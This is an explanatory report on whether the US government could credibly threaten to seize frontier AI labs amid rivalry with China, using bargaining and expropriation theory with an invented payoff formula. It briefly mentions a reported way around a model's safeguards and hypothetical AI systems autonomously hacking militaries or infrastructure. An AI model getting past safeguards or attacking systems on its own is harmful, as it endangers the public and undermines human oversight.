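# Competition with China and the Threat of a US Government Takeover of AI Labs

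## Who controls frontier AI, and what takeover and deal mean

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known American ones, and none is state-owned. The US government wants assured use of their models, especially for defence and intelligence, and a say in how the companies build and release them. It can bargain for both or threaten to take them. Competition with China complicates that choice because it gives the government reasons both to want control of the labs and to leave them alone.

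The conflict is plainest when a lab refuses the government's terms and the government threatens to force it to comply. In early 2026 Anthropic refused a contract with the Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He reportedly suggested that the act would let him force the company to hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to an article in The Atlantic reposted on libretechni.ca. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained on television of depending on "one provider who wants to insert their policy preferences" into an operation. At about the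 same time, someone asked an OpenAI official whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to a human-level AI. The official said no, adding that "we control which models we deploy," according to SoylentNews.

### What a frontier lab owns and depends on

A lab's central asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves. The lab also owns the code that trains and serves its models, and holds the data it has gathered. Its employees know how to use these together, and much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning it isn't written down and so can't be seized with the files.

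Other companies own most of the hardware that a frontier lab uses. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts about 5,300 staff and $131 billion of cash and short-term investments. Anthropic also has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At least $110 billion goes to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and Google is due another $111 billion. Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD design the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving customers took only $2.4 billion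 of an $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the remainder went on training and research. A government that seized Anthropic would get a fairly small workforce, some extremely valuable files and a very large set of contracts for other companies' machines.

Several of those suppliers are also investors. Anthropic's owners have included ordinary shareholders since the company priced its first public share sale on 18 November 2026 (Day, 2026, *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Government contracts supplied less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The US government therefore has little power over Anthropic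 as a buyer, and its power comes instead from rules that bind everyone else who deals with the company.

The government has used those rules. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security and that restricts federal and contractor use of its products. In June the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. The labs also need the government's help with chips, electricity and building permits, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out. Under an executive order of 2 June, officials may examine a lab's strongest new models for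 up to 30 days before public release, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, though developers may decline. None of these measures gave the government ownership of weights, code or data, or dictated where researchers work.

### From contract to seizure

Four terms cover most of what the government might do.

- A **negotiated deal** is a set of terms on access, oversight, security or ownership that a lab and the government both accept.
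- **Soft nationalisation** is growing state control over a lab through rules, contracts and pressure, while ownership stays private.
- **Nationalisation** is the transfer of a company or its main assets to state ownership, with or without consent.
- A **hostile takeover** happens when the government takes control of a lab, its models or its computers without the company's consent.

Nationalisation and hostile takeover overlap, but either can happen without the other. Nationalisation isn't hostile if shareholders welcome the buyout, and a government could carry out a hostile takeover of a model without nationalising the firm, by ordering it to surrender the weights. Proposals for nationalisation also differ widely in what the owners would receive. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* describes something close to a rescue, in which failing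 labs become public agencies and their product work is separated from their computing operations. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the state to expropriate the companies without any bailout for their owners.

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) gives the broadest catalogue of the milder options. It lists thirteen sets of policy levers, each running from standard regulation towards direct control. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to use them one after another as its security worries grow. Some readers objected that contracts and inspections should not be called nationalisation, since most American industries are regulated and nobody thinks of them as half-nationalised. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label fits some of the levers badly. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) uses the word much more broadly.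 It counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and export controls, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. That definition is too wide to be informative, since it would mean that much of the private defence industry was nationalised long ago.

The table sets out the main options, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Arrangement | What the government gains | Company's consent | Owner afterwards |
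|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for use | Use of a model on agreed terms | Yes | Private |
| Voluntary review before release | An early look at the model | Formally yes | Private |
| Compulsory reporting or licensing | Information, or the power to refuse permission | Not needed | Private |
| Export or customer restrictions | A veto over who gets the model | Not needed | Private |
| Compelled supply | Models or computing on the government's terms | No | Private |
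| Minority stake or "golden share" | A share of profits, or a veto over named decisions | Usually | Mostly private |
| Majority or full purchase | Control of the board and of strategy | With or without | State |
| Seizure of the company | Everything the company owns | No | State |

Most of the rows have American precedents. Cheng and Katzke cite the government's purchase of a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 and of the entire railway company Conrail in 1976. The 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. The clearest industry-wide bargain is the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. It relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond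 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The column on consent oversimplifies. A company may sign because it likes the terms or because it fears the consequences of refusing, and the signature looks the same either way. The June order makes review voluntary, but several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to new models.

Few observers expect the outcome in the bottom row. The Cairo Review essay describes an escalation from visibility (reporting and testing) to conditional permission for training and deployment, and then to integration with military and intelligence work. It treats nationalisation as a serious option only if those stages don't meet the government's needs or a crisis hits. The Atlantic interviewed about a dozen former officials, policy experts and legal scholars about the same range of options. It concluded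 that full seizure, with top researchers working inside secure Pentagon rooms and the military running the computers, was "in all likelihood not going to happen", as quoted in Claw Times.

### Ownership and control

Ownership is a claim on a company's value, and control is the power to decide what it does. In an ordinary firm, control comes with the shares, so a buyer who wants control has to pay for them. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government would pay $200 million for all the shares, or $102 million for 51%, which is enough to hire and fire the directors.

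At several AI companies, control is already separate from ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes. A nonprofit holds 26% of OpenAI and appoints its entire board. At Anthropic, a trust holds a class of share that lets it appoint a majority of the directors, and the founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Neither type of share carries a claim on the company's profits. Amazon and Google receive Anthropic shares that carry an economic interest but no vote.

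Porcaro concludes from this that the government might be able to control Anthropic for far less than it would cost to buy the company. The US Constitution requires just compensation for property that the state takes, but a government that took only the controlling shares might not owe the company's full value, then targeted at $1.4 trillion. This argument about price is a hypothesis, and Porcaro concedes that the approach would be novel, that courts might be sceptical and that engineers might leave.

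Government practice shows the same split between ownership and control. The Trump administration converted federal grants into a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, making the government one of its largest shareholders. It also took a golden share in US Steel, which gives it unusual power over the company's operations. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would take half the shares of the largest AI companies, along with votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. Kalash proposes that the state hold a small stake with its votes suspended, so that the public shares in the profits without ministers directing the models.

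Control of a frontier model consists of the powers to release it, use it and change it. Different parties can hold each power.

Release is the most visible of them. The June restrictions took Fable 5 off the market after its developer had judged it ready for the public. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review essay concludes that nobody had settled who had authority to delay or restrict a model, and that cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised an answer. The government already has much of what it wants on use. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks while the model remained privately owned. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was over the two uses the company would not allow.

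Custody of the weights matters most for the power to change a model. A customer who can use a model only through the company's service gets the behaviour the company trained into it, including refusals. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove those limits. A contract for access is therefore enough for a government that accepts the model as it is. If the government objects to the model's restrictions, it needs either the lab's cooperation or the weights and people who can retrain the model.

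In discussion of their essay, Cheng and Katzke also say that the government probably cares about controlling cyber operations and weapons and keeping the technology from China. They think it could do all of this with little or no ownership, and with much less say over commercial products. Given the legal and political trouble, they find it rather unclear what ownership would add.

### Two opposed intuitions about China

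Many people think competition with China settles who should control frontier AI, but they disagree on the answer. Some think it makes private control intolerable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a government-led programme to build human-level AI, and that Washington would commit fully. Leicht's *Locked Down* argues that states have kept their monopoly on violence through successive technological revolutions by absorbing the new weapons, and that they will treat frontier AI the same way. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Alex Karp, head of the military software company Palantir, told fellow executives that an industry that takes people's office jobs and also rejects the military will end up nationalised. The Cairo Review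 essay includes military dependence on the models and a Chinese breakthrough among the triggers for harder measures.

The contrary view is that competition with China is a reason not to disrupt American labs. Cheng and Katzke argue that policymakers would expect nationalisation to remove the competitors, incentives and variety of approaches that put those labs ahead. Adam Thierer makes a similar case against state ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The most telling evidence is that Trump dropped an earlier version of the June order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had called to argue that its 90-day review window would slow American labs against China. The episode shows that this argument can persuade Trump, but not that the window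 would have done any harm, since Musk and Zuckerberg run AI companies themselves. A seizure would presumably delay a lab more than a review would.

Akash, a reader replying to Cheng and Katzke, doubted that such obstacles would prevent a takeover. Akash argued that the legal and economic barriers look prohibitive at today's level of concern, but a government that came to see superintelligence as decisive for civilisation would find a way around them. Cheng and Katzke replied that official concern will probably rise over several years and that the government will try lighter measures in the meantime. They and Akash disagree mostly about how worried the government will become and how quickly.

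Both pulls can act on one government at once. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, in May 2026, some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others worked to expand agencies' access to them. The two intuitions also don't strictly contradict each other. The fear of losing time is a strong reason not to seize a lab but a much weaker reason not to impose a contract clause or a short review, so rivalry could make the government more demanding and less willing to seize. Whether a lab should then believe a threat of seizure depends on what the government would have reason to do if the lab refused its demands.

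An agreement between Washington and Beijing differs from all of these because it would be between two governments. It would cover matters such as testing for dangerous capabilities, warning each other of incidents and keeping weights secure. AI talks were on the agenda when the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, and they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Day. Washington can enforce a deal with a lab through courts, licences and purchasing, but it has no such authority over China. The two kinds of deal still affect each other. If both countries agreed to slow down, a takeover that disrupted an American lab for a few months would do the United States less harm.

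## When a threat of takeover is credible

A threat of takeover is credible if, once a lab has refused the government's terms, the government would have reason to carry out the threat rather than accept the refusal. Most of the theory is older than the AI industry and comes from the study of house sales, strikes, military deterrence and the seizure of foreign-owned mines and oilfields. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2023) applies game theory to AI companies, but it deals with regulation, which it models as a game between regulators and companies in which one side leads and the other follows.

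### What each side has without a deal

A party's outside option is what it can get if bargaining fails. Negotiators call this the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. Roger Fisher and William Ury coined the term in *Getting to Yes* (1981), according to CRInfo (2003), an online guide to conflict resolution. They meant it as the standard for judging any offer. A deal is possible only if both sides prefer it to their alternatives.

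Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, corrects some common misreadings of the idea of a party's best alternative to a deal. The alternative can itself be a deal with somebody else. If Anthropic refuses a contract, for example, the Pentagon can try another lab. The alternative can also depend on the party being refused, as it does for a married couple, or for a manufacturer and its only supplier, who will probably still be together after the quarrel. Sebenius advises such parties to work out everything that would follow from saying no, including more talks. A frontier lab and the US government are in much the same position. The lab needs permits, chips and electricity whatever happens, and the government wants the country's best models to stay ahead of China's. Their realistic alternative to a deal may therefore be another, more bad-tempered negotiation.

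An outside option doesn't always improve its owner's terms. Suppose two equally patient people are dividing 100, and one of them could walk away with 30. The older convention in economics gave each side its outside option and split the rest equally, so this person would get 65. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that the option should make no difference unless its owner would take it. Someone who expects 50 from the bargain won't leave for 30, and the other party knows that. An outside offer of 60 would matter, because the other party would have to match it. Their experimental results fit this prediction better than the conventional one.

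*Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, by Abreu and Manea, studies a seller facing two buyers and finds that the principle holds in one standard class of equilibria, while others allow a range of prices and costly delay. The original analysis also let players leave only when rejecting a proposal, as *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* points out, whereas a government can act at any time. Still, the threat of a takeover shouldn't push a lab into a worse deal if the government would never prefer the takeover to the deal on offer.

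### Binding oneself to a threat

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats to do what someone would do anyway, such as fighting back when attacked, from threats to do something that would hurt both sides. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour is making the second kind of threat. It doesn't want to strike if the employer refuses, and the employer may guess this. The threat works only if the union first changes its own incentives or reveals incentives that the employer had missed.

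Schelling's example of a house buyer shows how changing one's own incentives can make a threat credible. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. He would now walk away from a higher price, so a seller who understands the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up the choice to pay more without a penalty, but he would gain nothing if the seller had made a binding commitment first or could pay the third party to cancel the bet.

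Governments can make a threat credible by binding themselves with laws or with public promises that would be humiliating to break. Congress could require the president to take over any lab that refused specified military work. A defence secretary's remark that he *could* invoke the Defense Production Act commits him to very little. Schelling warned that any discretion the threatener keeps will weaken the threat, because both sides will want to use it to avoid the damage when the time comes. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, adds that a threatener can also gain credibility by changing future payoffs or manipulating risk. A government can manipulate risk without promising a seizure by starting something that might get out of hand, such as an investigation that scares off a lab's customers and investors.

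Breaking a large threat into small ones may be the most practical way to make it credible. Schelling observed that a landlord will find it easier to remove tenants by cutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. Each step is small enough to be believable, and carrying out the early ones makes the later ones more plausible. The supply-chain designation of February 2026 and the export restrictions of June were both small steps of this kind. Such measures give the government a credible way to punish a refusal even if a takeover would be foolish. They also make a takeover harder to justify, because it has to be better than the lesser penalties as well as better than doing nothing.

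### Mines, oil wells and the obsolescing bargain

The best evidence on actual seizures comes from foreign investment. Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A multinational company gets good terms at first because the host country needs the company's money and skills. Once the company has built a mine, for example, power shifts to the government. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004) that this happens because the company's assets have become hostages.

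Governments have often seized foreign companies' investments. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count of at least 1,535 foreign firms that 76 developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. The paper's model explains why governments don't always do this. If a government and a company dealt with each other only once, the government would always seize the investment, so the company would never invest. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, the government has to weigh what it could seize now against the investment it would lose later. Companies gave governments reasons to keep dealing with them by using technology that was hard to run without them, introducing a steady flow of innovations and holding back crucial investments. For example, after Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in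 Canada in 1981, it resumed the work in six separate stages.

A frontier lab is a poor target for seizure by these standards. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) explains why mines and wells are ideal targets: the owner has already paid for them, nobody can move them, the technology for running them is easy enough to obtain, and the product sells at the same price whoever owns it. A model falls behind its competitors within months unless people keep improving it, and those people can resign. The data centres are more like mines, but other companies own most of them. A lab should therefore lose bargaining power with the government more slowly than an oil company does.

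*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that governments between 1960 and 2006 were more likely to nationalise oil assets when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak, even though nationalisation was inefficient. In the working-paper version, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, the argument depends on the government being unable to commit to not seizing the assets and the company being unable to commit to paying high taxes. A sudden rise in the value of an industry can therefore lead to a seizure that leaves both sides worse off than a good agreement would have.

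Shotts (2015), in *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem*, puts the government's choice in a single line, and covers domestic companies as well as foreign ones. A firm builds a factory that will earn long-run profits P₂. The government can tax those profits at rate t, or seize the factory and run it with effectiveness a, where a is at most 1. It also receives political benefits B from a seizure and pays political costs C. It seizes if

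aP₂ + B − C > tP₂

Higher profits make seizure more attractive only if a is greater than t, that is, if the government would get more from running the factory than from taxing it. Low taxes therefore put a firm in danger, because the government would give up little revenue by taking over. Shotts uses the inequality to explain why Mexico's mining and oil companies were safe from expropriation during the political upheaval of 1911 to 1929. The companies paid a lot of tax, the government lacked the expertise to run their operations, and the United States would have penalised Mexico for nationalising them.

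### A formula for the threat

A version for frontier labs has to include China, since months of disruption cost more when a rival is catching up. The formula below is this report's own. The value of a takeover to the government is

T = p·k·V − m·c − K

where

- p is the chance that the seizure stands, given that a court or Congress might reverse it;
- k is the share of the lab's capability that survives, which falls if researchers leave;
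- V is the value of full control over an undamaged lab;
- m is the number of months of disruption;
- c is the security cost of each month lost to China;
- K is compensation to the owners plus the political cost.

N is what the government still gets if the lab refuses and the government does nothing. It includes taxes, the uses the lab does allow, and the general advantage of having a leading lab in the country. The threat is credible only if T is greater than N.

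All the numbers in the table are invented, and the units are arbitrary. In every row p is 0.6 and K is 10. V is 100, c is 3 and N is 20, except where stronger rivalry with China doubles all three.

| Seizure | Rivalry | p·k·V | m·c | T | N | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging (k = 0.5, m = 6) | Original | 30 | 18 | 2 | 20 | No |
| Damaging (k = 0.5, m = 6) | Doubled | 60 | 36 | 14 | 40 | No |
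| Smooth (k = 0.9, m = 2) | Original | 54 | 6 | 38 | 20 | Yes |
| Smooth (k = 0.9, m = 2) | Doubled | 108 | 12 | 86 | 40 | Yes |
| Middling (k = 0.7, m = 5) | Original | 42 | 15 | 17 | 20 | No |
| Middling (k = 0.7, m = 5) | Doubled | 84 | 30 | 44 | 40 | Yes |

At the start, the damaging seizure is worth 18 less than leaving the lab alone. Doubling the stakes raises the value of this takeover but widens the shortfall to 26. The smooth seizure starts out worth 18 more than leaving the lab alone, and doubling the stakes increases that lead to 46. In these two cases, rivalry enlarges the existing gap. Two officials could therefore agree completely about the danger from China and still disagree about takeover, because one expects the researchers to stay and the other expects them to leave.

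Speed alone wouldn't make the damaging seizure worthwhile. If only half the capability survives, even an instant takeover with no disruption is worth 20, which is no better than leaving the lab alone.

The pattern depends on the strong assumptions that rivalry raises V, c and N in the same proportion and leaves p, k, m and K unchanged. Even then there are exceptions, such as the middling seizure. It initially falls short by 3, and only because of the fixed cost K. Doubling the other stakes makes K relatively small, so the empty threat becomes credible. Stronger rivalry favours takeover when p·k·V − m·c is greater than N and works against it when it is smaller. K affects only how strong the rivalry must be before the government acts.

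The assumption about N is probably the most fragile. A lab that refuses two military uses but sells the government everything else becomes more useful as rivalry grows, so N should rise. A lab that refused to work with the armed forces at all might be worth little more to them in a crisis than before. Suppose V and c triple in the damaging case while N stays at 20. T is then 26, and the government has reason to seize the lab despite the damage. As in Shotts's point about low taxes, a lab makes itself safer by giving the government plenty that it would lose in a takeover. Rivalry could also change the quantities the example holds fixed. Judges might defer to the president in an emergency, which would raise p, and voters might forgive more, which would lower K.

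The formula is also crude because it counts a seizure as worth nothing to the government if a court reverses it, although the lab would presumably return to work in some condition. Letting the government recover all of N in those cases would raise the value of the damaging seizure from 2 to 10, still well short of 20.

A more serious problem is that T is defined as if the government were a single person acting in the country's interest, when the decision depends on the value of T to whoever orders the takeover. In Christensen's model, a president may be out of office by the time the costs arrive, and so gives them less weight. Using data from 27 developing countries, Christensen finds support for the prediction that more electoral competition raises the risk of expropriation where competition is low to intermediate. American elections are more competitive than that, so the finding may not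 apply to the United States. But a president near the end of a term could still care a great deal about V and little about a lead lost two years later.

### How a credible threat changes the deal

A threat that passes the test T > N won't necessarily change the terms. In the smooth seizure, T is 38. If ordinary bargaining would give the government a deal worth 45, the reasoning of Binmore and colleagues implies that the threat is irrelevant, because the government wouldn't give up 45 to get 38. If ordinary bargaining would yield only 30, the lab has to improve its offer to about 38. If the lab could never offer more than 35, the government does better by seizing it, whether or not it has made a threat.

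The lab wants to know that the government will leave it alone if it agrees to a deal, but the government's promise is hardest to believe when takeover is most attractive. Suppose the two sides sign a deal worth 40 to the government when T is 38. If rivalry then doubles and T rises to 86, the deal has to become much more valuable too, or the government will be tempted to break it. This commitment problem is why Schelling regarded the right to be sued as an asset, because it lets a company make promises that others can rely on. Foreign investors can sometimes rely on a bilateral investment treaty. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal) shows how such a treaty can overcome the problem by restricting the host government's power to change the terms. An American lab dealing with its own government has to rely on domestic courts and contracts.

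A government could also try to show restraint by giving something up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of military resolve to a state that wants to convince a rival that it won't abuse a decisive advantage in AI. Its games include tying one's hands and accepting losses in advance. The same methods might reassure a lab. For example, Congress could pass a law that limited the president's power to seize one. This would make the government's promise of restraint more believable, but it would also make its threat of a takeover less credible.

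### Why an empty threat can still work

A lab has to guess T, and it may concede even if it thinks a takeover is unlikely. Let q be the lab's estimate of the chance that the government will go through with a takeover, L the lab's loss if it does, and x the lab's loss if it concedes. The lab should concede if q·L is greater than x. With invented values of 5% for q, 200 for L and 8 for x, the expected loss from a takeover is 10, so the lab concedes, even if the government never intended to act.

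Doubts about the government's motives keep q above zero. In Christensen's model, some presidents will seize anything they would gain by seizing, others never will, and investors can't tell in advance which kind they face. Officials might also seize a lab out of anger, or because they overrate their ability to run one. Schelling remarked that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. An official who seems not to care about the damage from a takeover has a similar advantage, though that pretense is hard to keep up for long in front of people who can see the damage.

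The lab's loss may also be almost as large if the seizure fails. While a court considers the case, customers can switch to competitors, lenders can hesitate and employees can leave. Winning a year later wouldn't undo that. Weak legal authority therefore discourages the government much more than it reassures the lab, because a low p reduces T directly but barely changes L. A company like Anthropic is particularly exposed because it needs steady revenue to meet computing commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

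Finally, the government deals with several labs and will deal with them again. Schelling noted that negotiators have an advantage when they can point to many other negotiations that a concession would damage. Let R be the value of the obedience that a takeover would win from the other labs. The government should then compare T + R with N. In the damaging case, R must exceed 18 for the threat to be credible, or 26 after the doubling.

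R could just as easily be negative. If seizing one lab leads others to hold back investment or researchers to work abroad, the government has damaged the industry it wanted to control. A government that carries out a threat also loses the leverage the threat gave it. Thomas and Worrall describe how the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka in 1963 over its nationalisation of American companies' petrol distribution facilities. The Sri Lankan government then nationalised nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities, because with the aid already gone it had nothing more to lose. Similarly, threatening to cancel federal contracts has less effect on a lab that has already lost them.

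### The lab's own alternatives

A lab can change the government's calculation as well as its own. Going to court lowers p and may increase m if a judge halts the transfer halfway. Sebenius sees a lawsuit as a step to prepare, and perhaps take, during negotiations, because it improves one's own alternative to a deal and worsens the other side's.

Publicity raises K if voters, investors or members of Congress sympathise with the company. It also makes it harder for the lab to concede. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that they can truthfully say they would lose their jobs if they accepted less. A lab that announces what it will never allow is in a similar position with its staff and customers. If the government does the same, neither side can back down. Schelling recommends giving the opponent an excuse to give way. New contract wording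 that both sides can describe as a victory may help more than another argument about who is right.

Delay helps whichever side can wait longer. Each month of stalemate over a model that the government badly wants harms national security, and stronger rivalry increases that harm, so competition with China can strengthen the position of a lab that stalls. But the lab has to keep paying for its computers in the meantime, and officials can make it harder to wait by restricting its sales. Schelling also points out that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it. A lab could, for example, sign long-term commitments to customers in allied countries, so that a takeover would require the government to break those commitments too.

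Departure affects k. Moving a whole company abroad would be difficult, since the company would lose its chips, most of its contracts and possibly its legal right to export the models. A threat by management to wreck the lab before surrendering it would fail the test Schelling applies to governments, because once the seizure had begun, the owners would usually do better to take the compensation. But a researcher who dislikes working for the state and has an offer from another company can resign without any loss, so employees don't need to bluff. The government would only need to believe that enough people would separately make that choice.

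## Why AI leadership is held to matter for national security

A government has a reason to threaten a frontier lab only if the lab controls something the government badly wants. People who think AI is that important usually argue that it makes armed forces and intelligence agencies more effective, is becoming a powerful tool for breaking into computers, and will strongly influence which economies grow fastest. They also argue that AI will speed up AI research, so a country with a slight lead could soon be far ahead. Most of the urgency comes from this last claim, because without it a country that fell behind could hope to catch up.

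### The strategic case

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) reports that China's armed forces already buy commercial Chinese models and have used some of DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Anthropic expects such uses to spread fast. It thinks a government that controls a model with a new skill, such as choosing targets, could deploy it in the field within weeks. That seems plausible for software that runs on equipment the forces already own, but much less so for anything that needs new weapons or training. Intelligence agencies can benefit sooner because so much of their work is reading, translating and breaking into networks.

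Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a bold version of the economic claim. He thinks fully automated labour could raise growth to tens of percent a year, with robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors. Anthropic's concern is more modest and closer to ordinary trade policy. If Chinese companies run the data centres and models that other countries depend on, Beijing gains influence over those countries.

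Aschenbrenner also made the best-known argument that a small lead could become decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays he published in June 2024, he starts from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war that killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could have the same effect, because superintelligence would compress a century of military invention into less than a decade.

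The argument is that a short lead in AI becomes a much longer technological lead once AI systems can do research themselves. If research then runs s times as fast, and the rival reaches that point m months after the leader, the leader will by then have made s × m months of progress at the ordinary pace. Aschenbrenner imagines a decade's advances in a year, so s is 10. A six-month lead is then worth five years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years, the gap between the two armies in the Gulf War.

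But s may be much smaller than 10. Anthropic points out that finding better algorithms takes a great deal of computing, so even a vast number of AI researchers would have to wait for machines to run their experiments on. Anthropic sees this as an advantage for the side with more chips. If s is only 2, a six-month lead is worth one year, and armies routinely cope with gaps of that size.

The leader also has only m months to turn its discoveries into working weapons or defences, because the rival will reach the same stage that much later, however far ahead the leader's research gets. Aschenbrenner admits that frictions could slow this down, but answers that the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves, for instance because they could shut down an unprepared military by hacking it. The case that a lead of only months matters therefore depends heavily on cyber operations,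 which don't require building factories first.

Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of the acceleration to check that it could still control its systems, but it almost certainly wouldn't dare to with a lead of only two months. Anthropic similarly expects companies to skimp on testing if Chinese labs are level with them or just behind.

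### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In *IV. The Project*, from the same series, Aschenbrenner forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work.) He expected the leading labs to agree to merge, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought a frightening event might set this off, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure by itself or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs. He thought the project could happen without literal nationalisation, and that the labs might end up with the sort of relationship that Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Pentagon.

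By December 2026 some of this had happened. A model had proved able to break into widely used software with very little human help, and officials were paying much closer attention to the labs. Aschenbrenner put quotation marks around "voluntarily" when he described how companies would join, and the reviews under the June 2026 order also seem voluntary only in name. But the labs haven't merged. They still compete with one another, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The government has relied mainly on contracts, restrictions and reviews rather than a single national project.

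Aschenbrenner's forecast has until the end of 2028 to come true, and it may be hard to tell whether it has, because "some form" of project is so broad. If a joint venture or a set of large defence contracts counts, he could be right without the government taking over anything.

In November 2024, five months after his essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. The program was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the federal system for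 defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

The two specific measures amount to a very large procurement programme, rather than the secret programme under army command that the name suggests. The commission wanted the state to pay private companies and give them priority. It didn't ask Congress to buy or seize them. A year later its top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

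### Anthropic's target and the evidence from Mythos

Anthropic published its own case for American AI leadership in May 2026, three months after the government declared the company a supply-chain risk. It argues that American labs are only several months ahead of Chinese ones, but that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 "may be possible" if policymakers act soon.

The plan depends mostly on chips. China can't make enough advanced chips, and Anthropic thinks Chinese labs have kept up by smuggling them, renting computers abroad and using distillation, which means training their own models to imitate large numbers of answers collected from a stronger model. Anthropic therefore wants tighter export controls, action against distillation and more sales of American AI abroad. These measures would help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors and opening markets to its products.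 Anthropic was also unlikely to recommend its own nationalisation. Even so, the measures would work through chip suppliers, customs officers and courts, and state ownership of the lab wouldn't make any of them work better.

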